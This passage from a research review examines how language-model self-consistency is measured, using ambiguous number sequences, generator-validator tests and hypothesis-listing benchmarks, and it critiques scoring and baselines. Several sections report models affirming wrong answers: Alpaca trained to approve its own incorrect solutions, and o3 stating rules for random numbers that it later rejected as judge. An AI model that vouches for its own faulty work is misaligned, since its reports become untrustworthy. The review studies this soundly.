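So far both answers have been valid. Real models also give invalid ones, and the scoring has to do something with them. Because Bartsch and colleagues require the rule to reproduce the numbers in the question, a pair with an invalid rule always counts as inconsistent. So does a valid rule paired with an invalid continuation, since a valid rule can only produce a valid next number. It follows that

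score = P(both answers valid) × P(agree, given that both are valid)

A model that never changes its choice but makes independent errors in 20% of its answers to each question scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A second model that errs only 5% of the time on each question, but whose valid answers agree in just 71% of cases, also scores 64%. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that is bad at arithmetic from one that is inconsistent.

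Scoring consistency separately from correctness means looking only at pairs in which both answers are valid. Bartsch and colleagues' appendix makes this partly possible, because it separates the results by whether the rule was correct. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and sequences of four numbers, 72% of all pairs were consistent, compared with 97% (70 of 72) of pairs with a correct rule. Most of the apparent inconsistency on these sequences therefore came from wrong rules. The two remaining conflicts may not be switches between valid answers either, since the appendix does not show whether the continuations were valid.

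Discarding invalid pairs skews the sample, because the remaining pairs come mostly from easy items. When the numbers were written in binary, GPT-4's rule was correct only 27% of the time, so a score computed only on valid pairs would use about a quarter of the data. The easy items may also have one obvious answer, which almost any model would give consistently.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. A model answers each of 100 test items twice. On the 50 easy items, both answers are always valid and always agree. On the 50 hard items, both answers are valid only 20% of the time, and half of those valid pairs agree. So 55 of the 60 valid pairs agree, which gives a conditional score of 92% and an unconditional score of 55%. Now suppose that a better model has the same preferences but makes no errors. All 100 pairs are valid and 75 agree, so both scores are 75%. The conditional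 score has fallen and the unconditional score has risen, although the choice on each item is exactly as stable as before.

If the tester draws enough samples to estimate agreement on each item and then weights every item equally, both models score 75%. Items on which a model never produces two valid answers still drop out, so the tester should report how many items the score is based on. Two models are best compared on the items that both can answer.

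*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models fail to apply a concept they have defined correctly. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. In those cases, they failed to apply the concept 40% of the time when generating or editing examples, and 55% when classifying them. The classification figure is doubled so that guessing would score 100%, which makes the raw error rate about 28%. Excluding incorrect definitions has little effect on these results because there were so few. But the application tasks have right and wrong answers, so the rate counts every failure to apply the concept, whether or not the model's interpretation of the concept had changed.

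### Generating an answer and then checking it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) starts from this example. In the simplest version of its test, the model writes an answer as the generator, then judges whether that answer is correct as the validator. The two responses are consistent if the validator answers yes.

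They point out that a model can score 100% on this version by saying yes to everything. To prevent this, they randomise which response counts as consistent, in one of two ways. On some tasks, the generator has to produce either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the validator has to tell which it was. On others, the validator sees two options in random order and has to pick the one that the generator offered as correct, or as the better rewrite. A model that always says yes, or always chooses option A, then scores 50%.

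| Task | What the model writes | What it then judges | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a correct and an incorrect answer | whether an answer is correct | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Plan arithmetic | an equation with one number changed to reach, or miss, a target | whether the equation holds | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Prompt prioritization | a text true to a persona, on a topic that conflicts with its beliefs | which of two personas would write it | 52.0% | 49.0% |
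| Question answering | a correct and a misleading answer | which is correct | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Style transfer | a rewrite that is, say, more humorous | which text is more humorous | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Harmful questions | a harmless or a harmful reply | whether the reply is harmful | – | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1% across the tasks, text-davinci-003 77.0%, GPT-4 75.8% and Alpaca-30B 59.9%. The OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they always gave the same stock reply. These figures date from June 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

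Errors also affect this score. In one of the planning problems, the model must change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11, which equals 109, to make the total 52. If it gives 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which equals 61, and then answers that the total is not 52, the second answer is correct, but the pair still counts as inconsistent.

The same problem has two solutions: change the 4 to 1, or the 11 to −8. A good validator should approve both. On an under-specified task, having a model generate an answer and then validate it can therefore test whether the model judges its own answer valid, but not whether it would give the same answer again.

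Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-30B on its own consistent answer pairs. After three rounds, its average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1% (the starting figure is higher than in the table because the model could reason step by step on two tasks). Accuracy generally rose too, but sometimes only slightly. On the planning task, consistency rose from 71.2% to 97.0%, while the share of correct solutions rose only from 44.1% to 47.5%. This suggests that the model had learned to approve many of its own wrong answers.

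### Ranking every candidate

Li and colleagues' test covers only the answers that a model actually generates. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, widen it to a whole set of candidate answers, each of which gets two scores:

generator score = log( p / (1 − p) )

validator score = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

Here p is the probability of the candidate's first token when the model produces an answer, and P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of those replies when it judges the candidate. The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two scores across all questions and candidates. This detects conflicts that the earlier test would miss. For example, the small model Gemma-2-2B agreed that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a low probability as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of".

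Correctness also affects this measure. If the generator and validator scores both separate right answers from wrong ones, they will correlate even if they order the answers within each group differently. The paper therefore also reports the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. For Gemma-2-2B on questions about categories, the correlation was 0.76 over all candidates but only 0.55 among the correct ones. RankAlign, which trains the model to rank candidates in the same order as validator and as generator, raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.88. On trivia questions, it made the model more consistent but less accurate. The correlation among correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the validator accepted fell from 64% to 40%.

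When a question has several correct answers, a low correlation between validator and generator scores across those answers need not be a fault. In a follow-up paper, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the question "What's an example of a noble gas?" Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a perfect validator should accept both with near certainty, but no one would expect a generator to name them equally often.

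Their solution is to subtract how readily the model gives the same answer when asked for a wrong one:

corrected score = log P(answer | asked for a correct answer) − log P(answer | asked for an incorrect answer)

Suppose a model asked to continue 7, 11, 15 answers 19 in 90% of cases and 15 in 10%. Asked for a wrong continuation, it answers 19 in 0.9% of cases and 15 in 0.1%. For each answer, the ratio of the first probability to the second is 100 to 1, so both get the same corrected score. A validator that accepts each answer at odds of 100 to 1 matches that score exactly. The derivation assumes an idealised agent and omits a factor that can't be measured directly, which the paper assumes is close to 1.

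Before any training, this correction raised the correlation on all three tasks tested: from 0.16 to 0.25 for following instructions, from 0.34 to 0.39 for writing code, and from 0.32 to 0.48 for naming members of a category. Part of the gap in the uncorrected measure therefore reflected only a preference for common answers. A variant that needs less compute subtracts the answer's probability when no question is given. According to the paper's text, this variant also helped on every task, but the paper's table shows the correlation for code falling from 0.34 to 0.22.

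The correction removes a model's preference among valid answers, which is what the test with rules and continuations measures. A model could get a perfect corrected score and fail the other test if it approved both 19 and 15 whenever asked, but gave 19 in one conversation and the bitwise rule in the next.

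## How consistent are models on ambiguous number sequences?

The main experiment with ambiguous sequences dates from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced the models it tested. The figures describe how those older models behaved, but the experiment is still the most direct test of whether a model's valid answers are consistent with each other.

Bartsch and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature zero. Each model gave the next number in a sequence in one conversation and the sequence's rule, as a one-line Python function, in another. Worked examples before each question showed the format. The printed prompt for continuations has eight examples, and the one for rules has six. The sequences had two, three or four numbers, and the main scores are averages over the three lengths.

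Before this, the models took an accuracy test on unambiguous sequences of four numbers. The original GPT-3, called davinci, gave the right rule for only 6% of them and the right next number for 20%, so the team left it out of the later experiments. The other three did better:

| Model (2023) | Right rule, unambiguous items | Right next number, unambiguous items | Consistency, ambiguous items | Consistency expected from random choice |
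|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 31% | 66% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 50% | 78% | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 79% | 82.2% | 15.2% |

### Why consistency is higher than rule accuracy

GPT-4 was consistent 82% of the time but found the right rule only 59% of the time. This may seem odd, because a pair of answers counts as consistent only if the rule is valid.

Part of the explanation is that the accuracy test accepted only the function that had produced the sequence, while the consistency test accepted any rule that fit it. If 2x had produced 4, 6, 8, a model would get no credit on the accuracy test for 2x + 2, which fits equally well.

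The ambiguous items also seem to have been easier. An ambiguous sequence has at least two valid continuations, which gives a model more ways to be right, and a rule has fewer numbers to fit when the question shows only two or three. A consistent pair needs both a valid next number and a valid rule, so GPT-4 must have given valid next numbers for at least 82% of the ambiguous sequences, compared with 79% of the unambiguous ones. Exact matching cannot explain that difference because it affected only the rules.

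Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from Python notation. Bartsch and colleagues' table of examples gives the rule for 4, 6, 8 as "lambda x: x + 2". This is a natural way to write "add 2 each time", but as a function of the position x it produces 3, 4, 5. A model that made the same slip would fail the test even if it had continued the sequence by adding 2.

### What the gap over random choice shows

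All three models were far more consistent than the random baseline, but the baseline is too low. It uses each model's error rate on the unambiguous items, and the exact-match rule inflated that rate. On the ambiguous items, at least 82% of GPT-4's pairs consisted of two valid answers. If each sequence had two valid continuations and GPT-4 had picked between them at random, its answers would have agreed at least 41% of the time. That figure would fall to 15% only if the typical sequence had five or six valid continuations.

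Bartsch and colleagues do not give a formula for the baseline, and it is hard to reconstruct. Multiplying each model's two accuracy figures gives 21%, 39% and 46%. Dividing these products by the number of valid answers per sequence would give the published baselines only if that number were 2.4 for the first model, 3.9 for the second and 3.1 for the third, even though all three saw the same sequences.

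A better baseline would account for preferences that both contexts share. For example, if a model chose the simpler of two answers 90% of the time in each context, the baseline would be 82%, the same as GPT-4's score. The published figures do not include how often each model gave the simpler answer, so calculating this baseline would require rerunning the test.

Models plausibly share a strong preference on many of these items. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 can continue with 5 or, if the rule takes remainders after division by 5, with 0. Almost any model would answer 5 and give a rule that counts upwards.

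*CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, includes an extreme case from newer models. Participants saw three outputs of an unknown program, 15, 39 and 35, and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, always on the grounds that the numbers were odd. *CogGym* features this example because the models differed so sharply from people, so it is not typical. But a model with such strong preferences could score close to 100% on a consistency test without keeping track of a choice.

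The 2023 scores therefore show only that the models tended to favour compatible answers in the two conversations.

### Changing the prompt, the base and the length

Bartsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes to the set-up. They concluded that their findings were robust, but this holds for only some of the changes.

The researchers first varied the task wording, which hardly changed the share of consistent pairs. In one version, they asked the model for the most likely answer. In another, they told it that it would have to answer a second question separately and should make the two answers match. In the third, they told it to choose at random if several answers fitted.

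The request for a random choice is a weak test because the team kept the temperature at zero. Suppose a model normally gives 19 a probability of 90% and 15 a probability of 10%, and the instruction to choose randomly changes these to 55% and 45%. That would be a large change in the requested direction, but greedy decoding would still return 19 every time. With sampling, agreement would have fallen from 82% to about 50% if the instruction had the same effect in both conversations. Under greedy decoding, the instruction can lower consistency only if it changes the most probable answer in one conversation but not the other.

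Asking for matching answers had a different problem, at least for GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's inconsistent pairs contained an invalid rule, and telling a model to be consistent does not help it find a valid one.

The team also asked the model to answer as someone else. Language models learn from text by many authors, so a prompt might make a model imitate a more or less consistent speaker. According to *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, the slides on these experiments, the speakers were GPT-1, GPT-3 and "a smart human". The slides report no meaningful effect but describe the results as early. The published paper does not give separate figures for each speaker, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the test could have missed.

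Changing the number format or sequence length made much more difference. In the binary version, 7, 11, 15 becomes 111, 1011, 1111. The table is based on results in the paper's appendix. Its last column shows the share of valid rules that also produced the model's continuation.

| Model (2023) | Format | Numbers shown | Valid rule | Consistent pair | Valid rules that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
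| GPT-4 | decimal | 2 | 91% | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | decimal | 4 | 72% | 72% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | binary | 2 | 34% | 19% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | binary | 4 | 27% | 25% | 85% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | decimal | 2 | 54% | 40% | 70% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | decimal | 4 | 69% | 67% | 94% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | binary | 2 | 12% | 11% | 75% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | binary | 4 | 13% | 11% | 85% |

(The fifth column includes a few pairs, never more than 2%, in which the rule did not fit the question but did produce the model's continuation.)

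Binary numbers reduced GPT-4's consistency from 72–88% to 19–25%, and gpt-3.5-turbo's from 40–67% to 11%. Bartsch and colleagues still count this as a successful robustness check, because models that gave more valid rules were also more consistent in both formats. But that correlation is nearly automatic, because almost no pair with an invalid rule counts as consistent. A model that finds a valid rule 13% of the time therefore cannot be consistent much more often than that.

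The last column shows that with two decimal numbers, only 3% of GPT-4's valid rules conflicted with its continuation, compared with 44% with two binary numbers. Invalid rules were therefore not the only problem with the harder binary format. The appendix does not show whether GPT-4 chose different rules in the two conversations or chose the same rule and made a mistake when working out the next number in binary.

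Lengthening the sequences from two decimal numbers to four lowered GPT-4's consistency from 88% to 72% but raised gpt-3.5-turbo's from 40% to 67%. Extra numbers rule out some competing answers, which should help consistency, but a rule also has to fit more numbers. GPT-4 found fewer valid rules for the longer sequences, while gpt-3.5-turbo found more.

The scores for gpt-3.5-turbo also conflict with the main experiment, in which it averaged 74.7% over the three sequence lengths. With scores of 40% on two numbers and 67% on four, it would have needed 117% on three to reach that average. So its consistency scores on two and four numbers in the main experiment must have averaged at least 8 points higher than these.

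The likely reason is that the later prompts asking for rules fixed the starting index, which the main prompt had left open. So other changes to the instructions probably had a large effect, even though switching among the three task wordings had little. GPT-4's figures do not show the same conflict.

### Does consistency emerge with capability?

Bartsch and colleagues suggest in their abstract that self-consistency "arises as an emergent capability without specifically training for it". Consistency and accuracy both rose from each model to the next, but three models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the models, which differed in training data and methods as well as in capability, so any of these differences could have caused the increase in consistency.

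The authors are more cautious in their limitations section. They believe the increase came from pre-training and from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, but they acknowledge that OpenAI might have trained the models for consistency across contexts. If it did, the result would not be emergent in their sense.

"Emergent" often describes an ability that weaker models lack and stronger ones have. The scores of 67%, 75% and 82% look more like a steady rise. Results for davinci, a weaker model, would have made the comparison more useful, but they are missing from the published consistency results.

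According to the slides, when davinci judged a pair of its own answers to be consistent, it was right 37% of the time, and it accepted 97% of the pairs that really were consistent. Its true consistency was therefore at most about 38%, even if it accepted every pair. That is well below text-davinci-003's 67%, which fits the claim that consistency rises with capability. But davinci was also very poor at writing rules, which alone could explain a low score.

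Better rule-writing probably accounts for much, but not all, of the trend among the other models too. On sequences of four decimal numbers, 94% of gpt-3.5-turbo's valid rules matched its continuation, close to GPT-4's 97%. On sequences of two numbers, the figures were 70% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 97% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore more consistent on the short sequences even counting only valid rules. It may have had stronger preferences or just made fewer mistakes in its continuations.

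### Models as judges of their own answers

Bartsch and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own consistency. They showed it the sequence with its continuation added, along with the rule it had given in the other conversation, and asked it to answer Y or N to whether the two were consistent. The two weaker models answered Y too often, while GPT-4, the most consistent model, answered Y too rarely.

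The slides break the judgements down further, although these are early results and may not match the published ones:

| Model (2023) | Pairs it accepted that were consistent | Consistent pairs that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 37% | 97% |
| text-davinci-003 | 91% | 94% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 82% |

When GPT-4 judged a pair consistent, it was almost always right, but it judged 18% of its consistent pairs inconsistent. These figures imply that it underestimated its consistency by about 16%, while text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo overestimated theirs by only about 3%. In their conclusion, Bartsch and colleagues describe both the underestimates and the overestimates as strong, so the overestimates may have been larger in the final experiment.

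The paper mainly compares the share of pairs that were consistent with the share that the model called consistent. These shares can match even when the model misjudges many pairs. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs are consistent, and a model accepts 40 of those and all 30 inconsistent ones. It looks perfectly calibrated because it called 70 pairs consistent, but it misjudged 60.

It is also doubtful that this task measures self-knowledge. The prompt contains everything needed for the check, so another model or a short program could do it. GPT-4's rejections may just be errors in working out what the code outputs without running it. For example, (3x) OR 3 produces 7, 11, 15, 15 if x starts at 2. A model that starts at 0 gets 3, 3, 7 and may wrongly conclude that the rule does not fit. Such errors were more likely because the model had to answer with a single letter, without working through the calculation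 first.

The worked examples may not have helped either. In the printed prompt, four of the six have the answer "yes", and in the two with the answer "no", the rule has already failed by the second number. None of them has a conflict that appears only at the last number, as happens when a model gives a valid rule in one conversation and a different valid continuation in the other.

### Stating rules for random numbers

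The prompts in this experiment always asked for a rule, and every sequence had one. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) examines what models do when there is no intended rule. Its title comes from Francis Bacon's term for the human tendency to see more order in the world than there is.

Five models were shown five numbers from each of 724 series and asked to explain "the regularity" in one sentence. Some series were arithmetic or geometric, some were regular except for one number that was off by 1, and 200 were random (half of these always increased). OpenAI's o3 then judged all the explanations, including its own. It accepted any explanation that did not contradict the numbers. For the random series and those with one number off by 1, it also accepted the answer that the series was random.

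Every model explained all the arithmetic series correctly. On the 100 fully random series, o3 had the highest success rate, at 52%. Ishikawa and colleagues describe this as o3 judging only 52 of its 100 rules valid, but 28 of those 52 answers were that the series was random. Of the 72 rules o3 did propose, it accepted 24 and rejected the other two thirds.

A second version of the prompt also allowed the model to call a series random if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the results for the same 100 random series under both prompts.

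| Model (2025) | Rules stated, original prompt | Of these, judged valid | Rules stated, "random" allowed | Of these, judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 24 | 13 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 29 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

When o3 was allowed to answer "random", its rejected rules fell from 48 to 6. For every model except Gemini, then, most of the false rules seem to have come from asking the question in a way that assumed there was a pattern.

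Ishikawa and colleagues go further and conclude that o3 stated rules that it recognised as wrong. Their experiment does not quite show this. o3 did the judging afterwards, with a different prompt that described how the series had been generated. As judge, it therefore presumably had the information that the series was random, which it lacked when it proposed the rule. Its judgments were also imperfect. In a preliminary test, its labels matched the researchers' for 17 of 21 explanations, although only one of the four differences was about whether an explanation was acceptable.

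Even the random series can have a pattern, since any five numbers will fit some rule. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3's rule was that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24, which is valid however the numbers were produced. Other answers were wrong. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This turns 54 into 74, but it turns 74 into 18 instead of 24.

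This matters for interpreting the 2023 consistency scores. A model that cannot find a rule may write one anyway because the prompt asks for it. If that rule conflicts with the model's continuation, the model may have continued the sequence without using any rule, rather than switched from one valid answer to another.

Outside number series, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on two tasks about correlations and one about conspiracy beliefs, and found that most of the models inferred non-existent relationships more strongly than people did.

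### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the ambiguous-sequence experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer tests are similar, but each lacks an essential feature. Hernández-Orallo gave his 2026 sequence test to twelve models, but the test excludes ambiguous items by design. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) studied self-consistency under ambiguity in GPT-4o and five other models, but it used ambiguous names instead of numbers.

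Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in writing rules. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could write Python code for sequences from an online encyclopedia. In results updated in 2025, a November 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo wrote fully correct code for 14% of the recent sequences labelled easy, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 68% for o3. The models were given a definition of each sequence, so they did not have to discover the rule. A consistency test that penalises invalid code would probably give newer models higher scores even if their choices were no more stable.

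Better models can still fail to follow a rule they have identified. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models long records of rock-paper-scissors games. Some players followed a fixed rule, such as always responding in a certain way to the opponent's last move. The models had to identify each player's strategy and predict their next move. Even when the models identified the strategy correctly, GPT-5 got about 10% of next moves wrong, GPT-5-mini about 30%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model about 3%.

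Conversely, some models generated moves that followed the right rule without having named the right player. When a model's stated rule does not match its continuation, the model may therefore have failed to carry out the rule it stated, or failed to describe the rule it followed.

Giving the model the rule does not always help. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could determine if all the numbers in a list were positive. One prompt told the model to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This improved its accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew longer.

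Models seem to be more consistent when they state the rule and apply it within the same prompt. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a model learned to classify objects from examples. When the prompt also asked for its rule, 96.3% of its labels agreed with the rule it gave. On a second set of problems, with more complex logical rules, the figure was 95.5% in the sample the researchers checked. The model's accuracy towards the end of that task was only 69%, so its labels usually followed its own rule even when that rule was wrong.

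## Do models keep track of the valid answers they do not give?

A model that always continues 7, 11, 15 with 19 may have found only that answer, or it may also have found 15 but ranked 19 higher. These cases look the same under greedy decoding. To look for the unchosen answers, Bartsch and colleagues examined the probabilities behind one model's answers and asked three models to list every valid answer.

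### A test that uses only the order of probabilities

An unchosen answer passes the probability test if it is more probable than every invalid answer:

P(c′ | S) > P(z | S) for every invalid answer z

Here S is the sequence and c′ is a valid continuation other than the model's top choice. Suppose a model gives its top choice, 19, a probability of 90%, the valid alternative 15 a probability of 2%, and the invalid number 23 a probability of 0.5%. Then 15 passes, as long as no other invalid number is above 2%. If 23 had 3% instead, 15 would fail.

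The test is "nonparametric" in that it uses only the order of the probabilities, not their size. Bartsch and colleagues chose this because training on human feedback can push nearly all of a model's probability onto one answer, so a low probability may understate the model's confidence in an alternative. They still assume that higher probability means higher confidence, which can also fail. They acknowledge that some sequences may get more probability because they are common in training text. Also, 15 is already in the question, which could make a model more likely to repeat it.

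OpenAI's public interface gave token probabilities for only one of the models, text-davinci-003, and only for the five most probable tokens. The abstract concludes that "even highly self-consistent models" compute several responses, but text-davinci-003 was the least consistent of the three models in the main experiment. The five-token limit also complicates the scoring. A sequence failed if the five tokens included an invalid answer but left out a valid one. The paper does not explain how a sequence was scored if the five tokens included neither an invalid answer nor the alternative valid answer.

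For continuations, the plotted pass rates range from about 73% to 90%, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt and the types of function those examples used. For rules, the researchers switched to multiple choice so that a single token could stand for a whole function. The best pass rate was 30%. Whether that beats chance depends on the number of options, which the paper doesn't give. With two valid and two invalid options, for example, a random ranking would put both valid ones on top one time in six (17%).

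An example in *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, the slides on the same project, casts some doubt on the higher pass rates as well. It uses the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and two valid rules, x¹ and x + 0, which both give 5 as the next number. The model passes because it assigns 5 a higher probability than 21 or 6, but 5 is also the obvious first choice, so the item doesn't test whether the model detects an alternative. (The slide counts 6 as invalid, although a rule that skips multiples of 5 produces it.) If the published test chose its options in the same way, some of its passes show only that the model preferred a right answer to wrong ones.

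### Is one in a million a significant weight?

According to the abstract, models usually place "significant weight" on alternative answers. The paper reports a median log probability of about −13.8 for valid continuations that the model did not choose, and −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about one in a million and one in a billion.

A user sampling at temperature 1 would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing an answer with a probability of one in a million. At temperature 2, that answer would still be only about a thousandth as likely as a dominant first choice. The paper's warning that common sampling methods "may equally" pick the alternatives therefore does not hold for a typical alternative, though some unchosen valid answers may have been much more probable than the median.

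The medians may also be artifacts of the code. Both match the natural logarithms of round numbers, one millionth (−13.82) and one billionth (−20.72). This could be a coincidence, or the code may have filled in a fixed small value whenever an answer was missing from the five visible tokens. The plotted values range more widely than these two, but a median can still fall on a placeholder if many answers share it. If valid and invalid answers had different placeholders, the gap between the medians would come from the code rather than the model. The paper doesn't mention placeholders, so the released code should be checked for them before anyone relies on the medians.

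If the medians are real measurements, the typical unchosen valid answer was a thousand times as probable as the typical invalid one. This does not necessarily mean that the model worked out a second rule. Valid continuations tend to be close in size to the numbers before them, whereas a randomly chosen wrong function can produce a distant number, such as 21 after 1, 2, 3, 4. A model that favoured numbers of about the right size would show a similar gap. A fairer comparison would use invalid numbers of the same size as the valid ones.

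Besides output probabilities, researchers can examine a model's hidden states, the internal values it computes before it produces an answer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses these states into a small set of codes and measures how much information the codes carry about a correct path that the model did not take, compared with an incorrect decoy path. A ratio above one means the codes carry more information about the unused correct path. The ratio was higher in a model trained to predict several tokens ahead than in one trained to predict only the next token, and the model trained to predict several tokens was also more accurate.

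This evidence avoids the problem of tiny output probabilities, but *Before the Choice* (2026) points out a different weakness. A hidden state may reveal valid alternatives simply because it encodes the structure of the task, just as a map of a maze contains every route through it, whether or not anyone has planned one. The decoder that researchers trained to read the hidden state may also have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself.

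### Asking for a list

In their other experiment, Bartsch and colleagues asked the models to list all the valid answers to an ambiguous sequence, up to five. They scored the lists on precision, the share of listed answers that are valid, and recall, the share of valid answers that appear on the list. For example, the valid continuations of 2, 3, 4 are 5, 6 and 0. A model that lists 5, 6, 8 and 13 has a precision of 50% and a recall of 67%.

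The plotted precision scores run from about 0.4 to 0.8, so even the best lists contained roughly one invalid answer in five, though the paper describes precision as high. Recall reached at most 0.41 for continuations and 0.49 for rules. For rules, text-davinci-003 had the highest recall, with GPT-4 close behind. Bartsch and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-003 kept a wider range of options because it had less training on human feedback. But its precision was low, so it may just have listed more guesses.

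The limit of five may explain part of the low recall for rules. If functions with different code count separately, at least 19 of the 197 functions in the dataset produce 2, 3, 4 from some starting point, so a list of five could contain at most about a quarter of them. The paper doesn't make clear whether it also cut the list of correct answers to five.

Recall rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, which had room for only about ten. The scores therefore partly reflect how well a model had learned the listing task, and more examples might have raised them.

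Alternative rules did much worse than alternative continuations on the probability test, but recall was slightly higher for rules when models were asked to list answers. One explanation is that a model searches for new answers as it writes a list, so the list need not match the answers it had available when it gave only one. The paper does not report whether the answers a model lists are the ones it gives high probability, a question raised in the slides.

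### Counting every valid hypothesis

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, a benchmark revised in 2026, made the listing of alternatives the main task. A program first works out every hypothesis that fits some data, and a model then proposes hypotheses one at a time. There are three kinds of problem:

- **Causal graphs.** The model sees which variables change when an experimenter disturbs another variable, and proposes a diagram of arrows that would explain this. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing. The chain A → B → C fits, and so does the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C.
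- **Block structures.** The model sees from above which squares of a grid are occupied, and proposes how high the blocks are stacked on each. No block may float. With three occupied squares and a maximum height of three, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid structures.
- **Boolean expressions.** The model sees whether a trait appears for some combinations of two parents' traits, and proposes a logical formula for it. If all it knows is that the trait appears when both parents have it, then "x AND y", "x OR y" and "x" all fit.

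Let N be the number of proposals and K the number of valid hypotheses. Chen and colleagues compute three scores:

validity = valid proposals / N

uniqueness = different proposals / N

recovery = different valid proposals / K

Suppose there are ten valid hypotheses and a model makes ten proposals. Eight are valid but include only five different hypotheses, and the other two are different invalid ones. Validity is 80%, uniqueness 70% and recovery 50%. Uniqueness also rises when a model makes varied mistakes, so it is hard to interpret without the other two scores. Llama 3.3 had 86% uniqueness on the middle level of causal problems but only 18% validity.

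Recovery also depends on what counts as a different hypothesis. In the Boolean problems, the checker ignores the order of terms and simple repetition, but it counts "NOT (x AND y)" and "(NOT x) OR (NOT y)" as two hypotheses even though they always give the same result. In the sequence test, two rules instead agree if they produce the same next number.

The table gives recovery in percent at the easy, middle and hard levels. In most runs, the number of proposals equaled the number of valid hypotheses, so a model could reach 100% only if it made no mistakes and never repeated itself.

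| Model (2024–25) | Causal graphs | Block structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 72 / 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 95 | 100 / 72 / 47 |
| Grok 4 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 51 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 / 93 / 80 | 96 / 99 / 85 | 83 / 54 / 36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78 / 65 / 51 | 100 / 78 / 49 | 70 / 48 / 24 |
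| GPT-4o | 61 / 38 / 7 | 59 / 31 / 14 | 38 / 27 / 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 / 18 / 2 | 19 / 9 / 6 | 29 / 15 / 11 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that validity often stays high while uniqueness and recovery fall as the number of valid hypotheses grows, a pattern they call mode collapse. GPT-4o fits this pattern well on the hardest causal problems, where 73% of its proposals were valid but it recovered only 7% of the valid hypotheses. The three strongest models, however, recovered nearly all the valid hypotheses on causal graphs and block structures, so the pattern does not hold for them on those tasks.

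Every model had low recovery on the hardest Boolean problems, but repetition was not always the cause. The number of proposals equals the number of valid hypotheses, so validity minus recovery gives the share of proposals that repeated a valid hypothesis already proposed.

| Model, hardest Boolean level | Validity | Uniqueness | Recovery | Valid repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 50% | 48% | 17% |
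| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 49% | 47% | 5% |
| Grok 4 | 41% | 38% | 37% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 37% | 36% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37% | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 21% | 14% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 14% | 11% | 56% |

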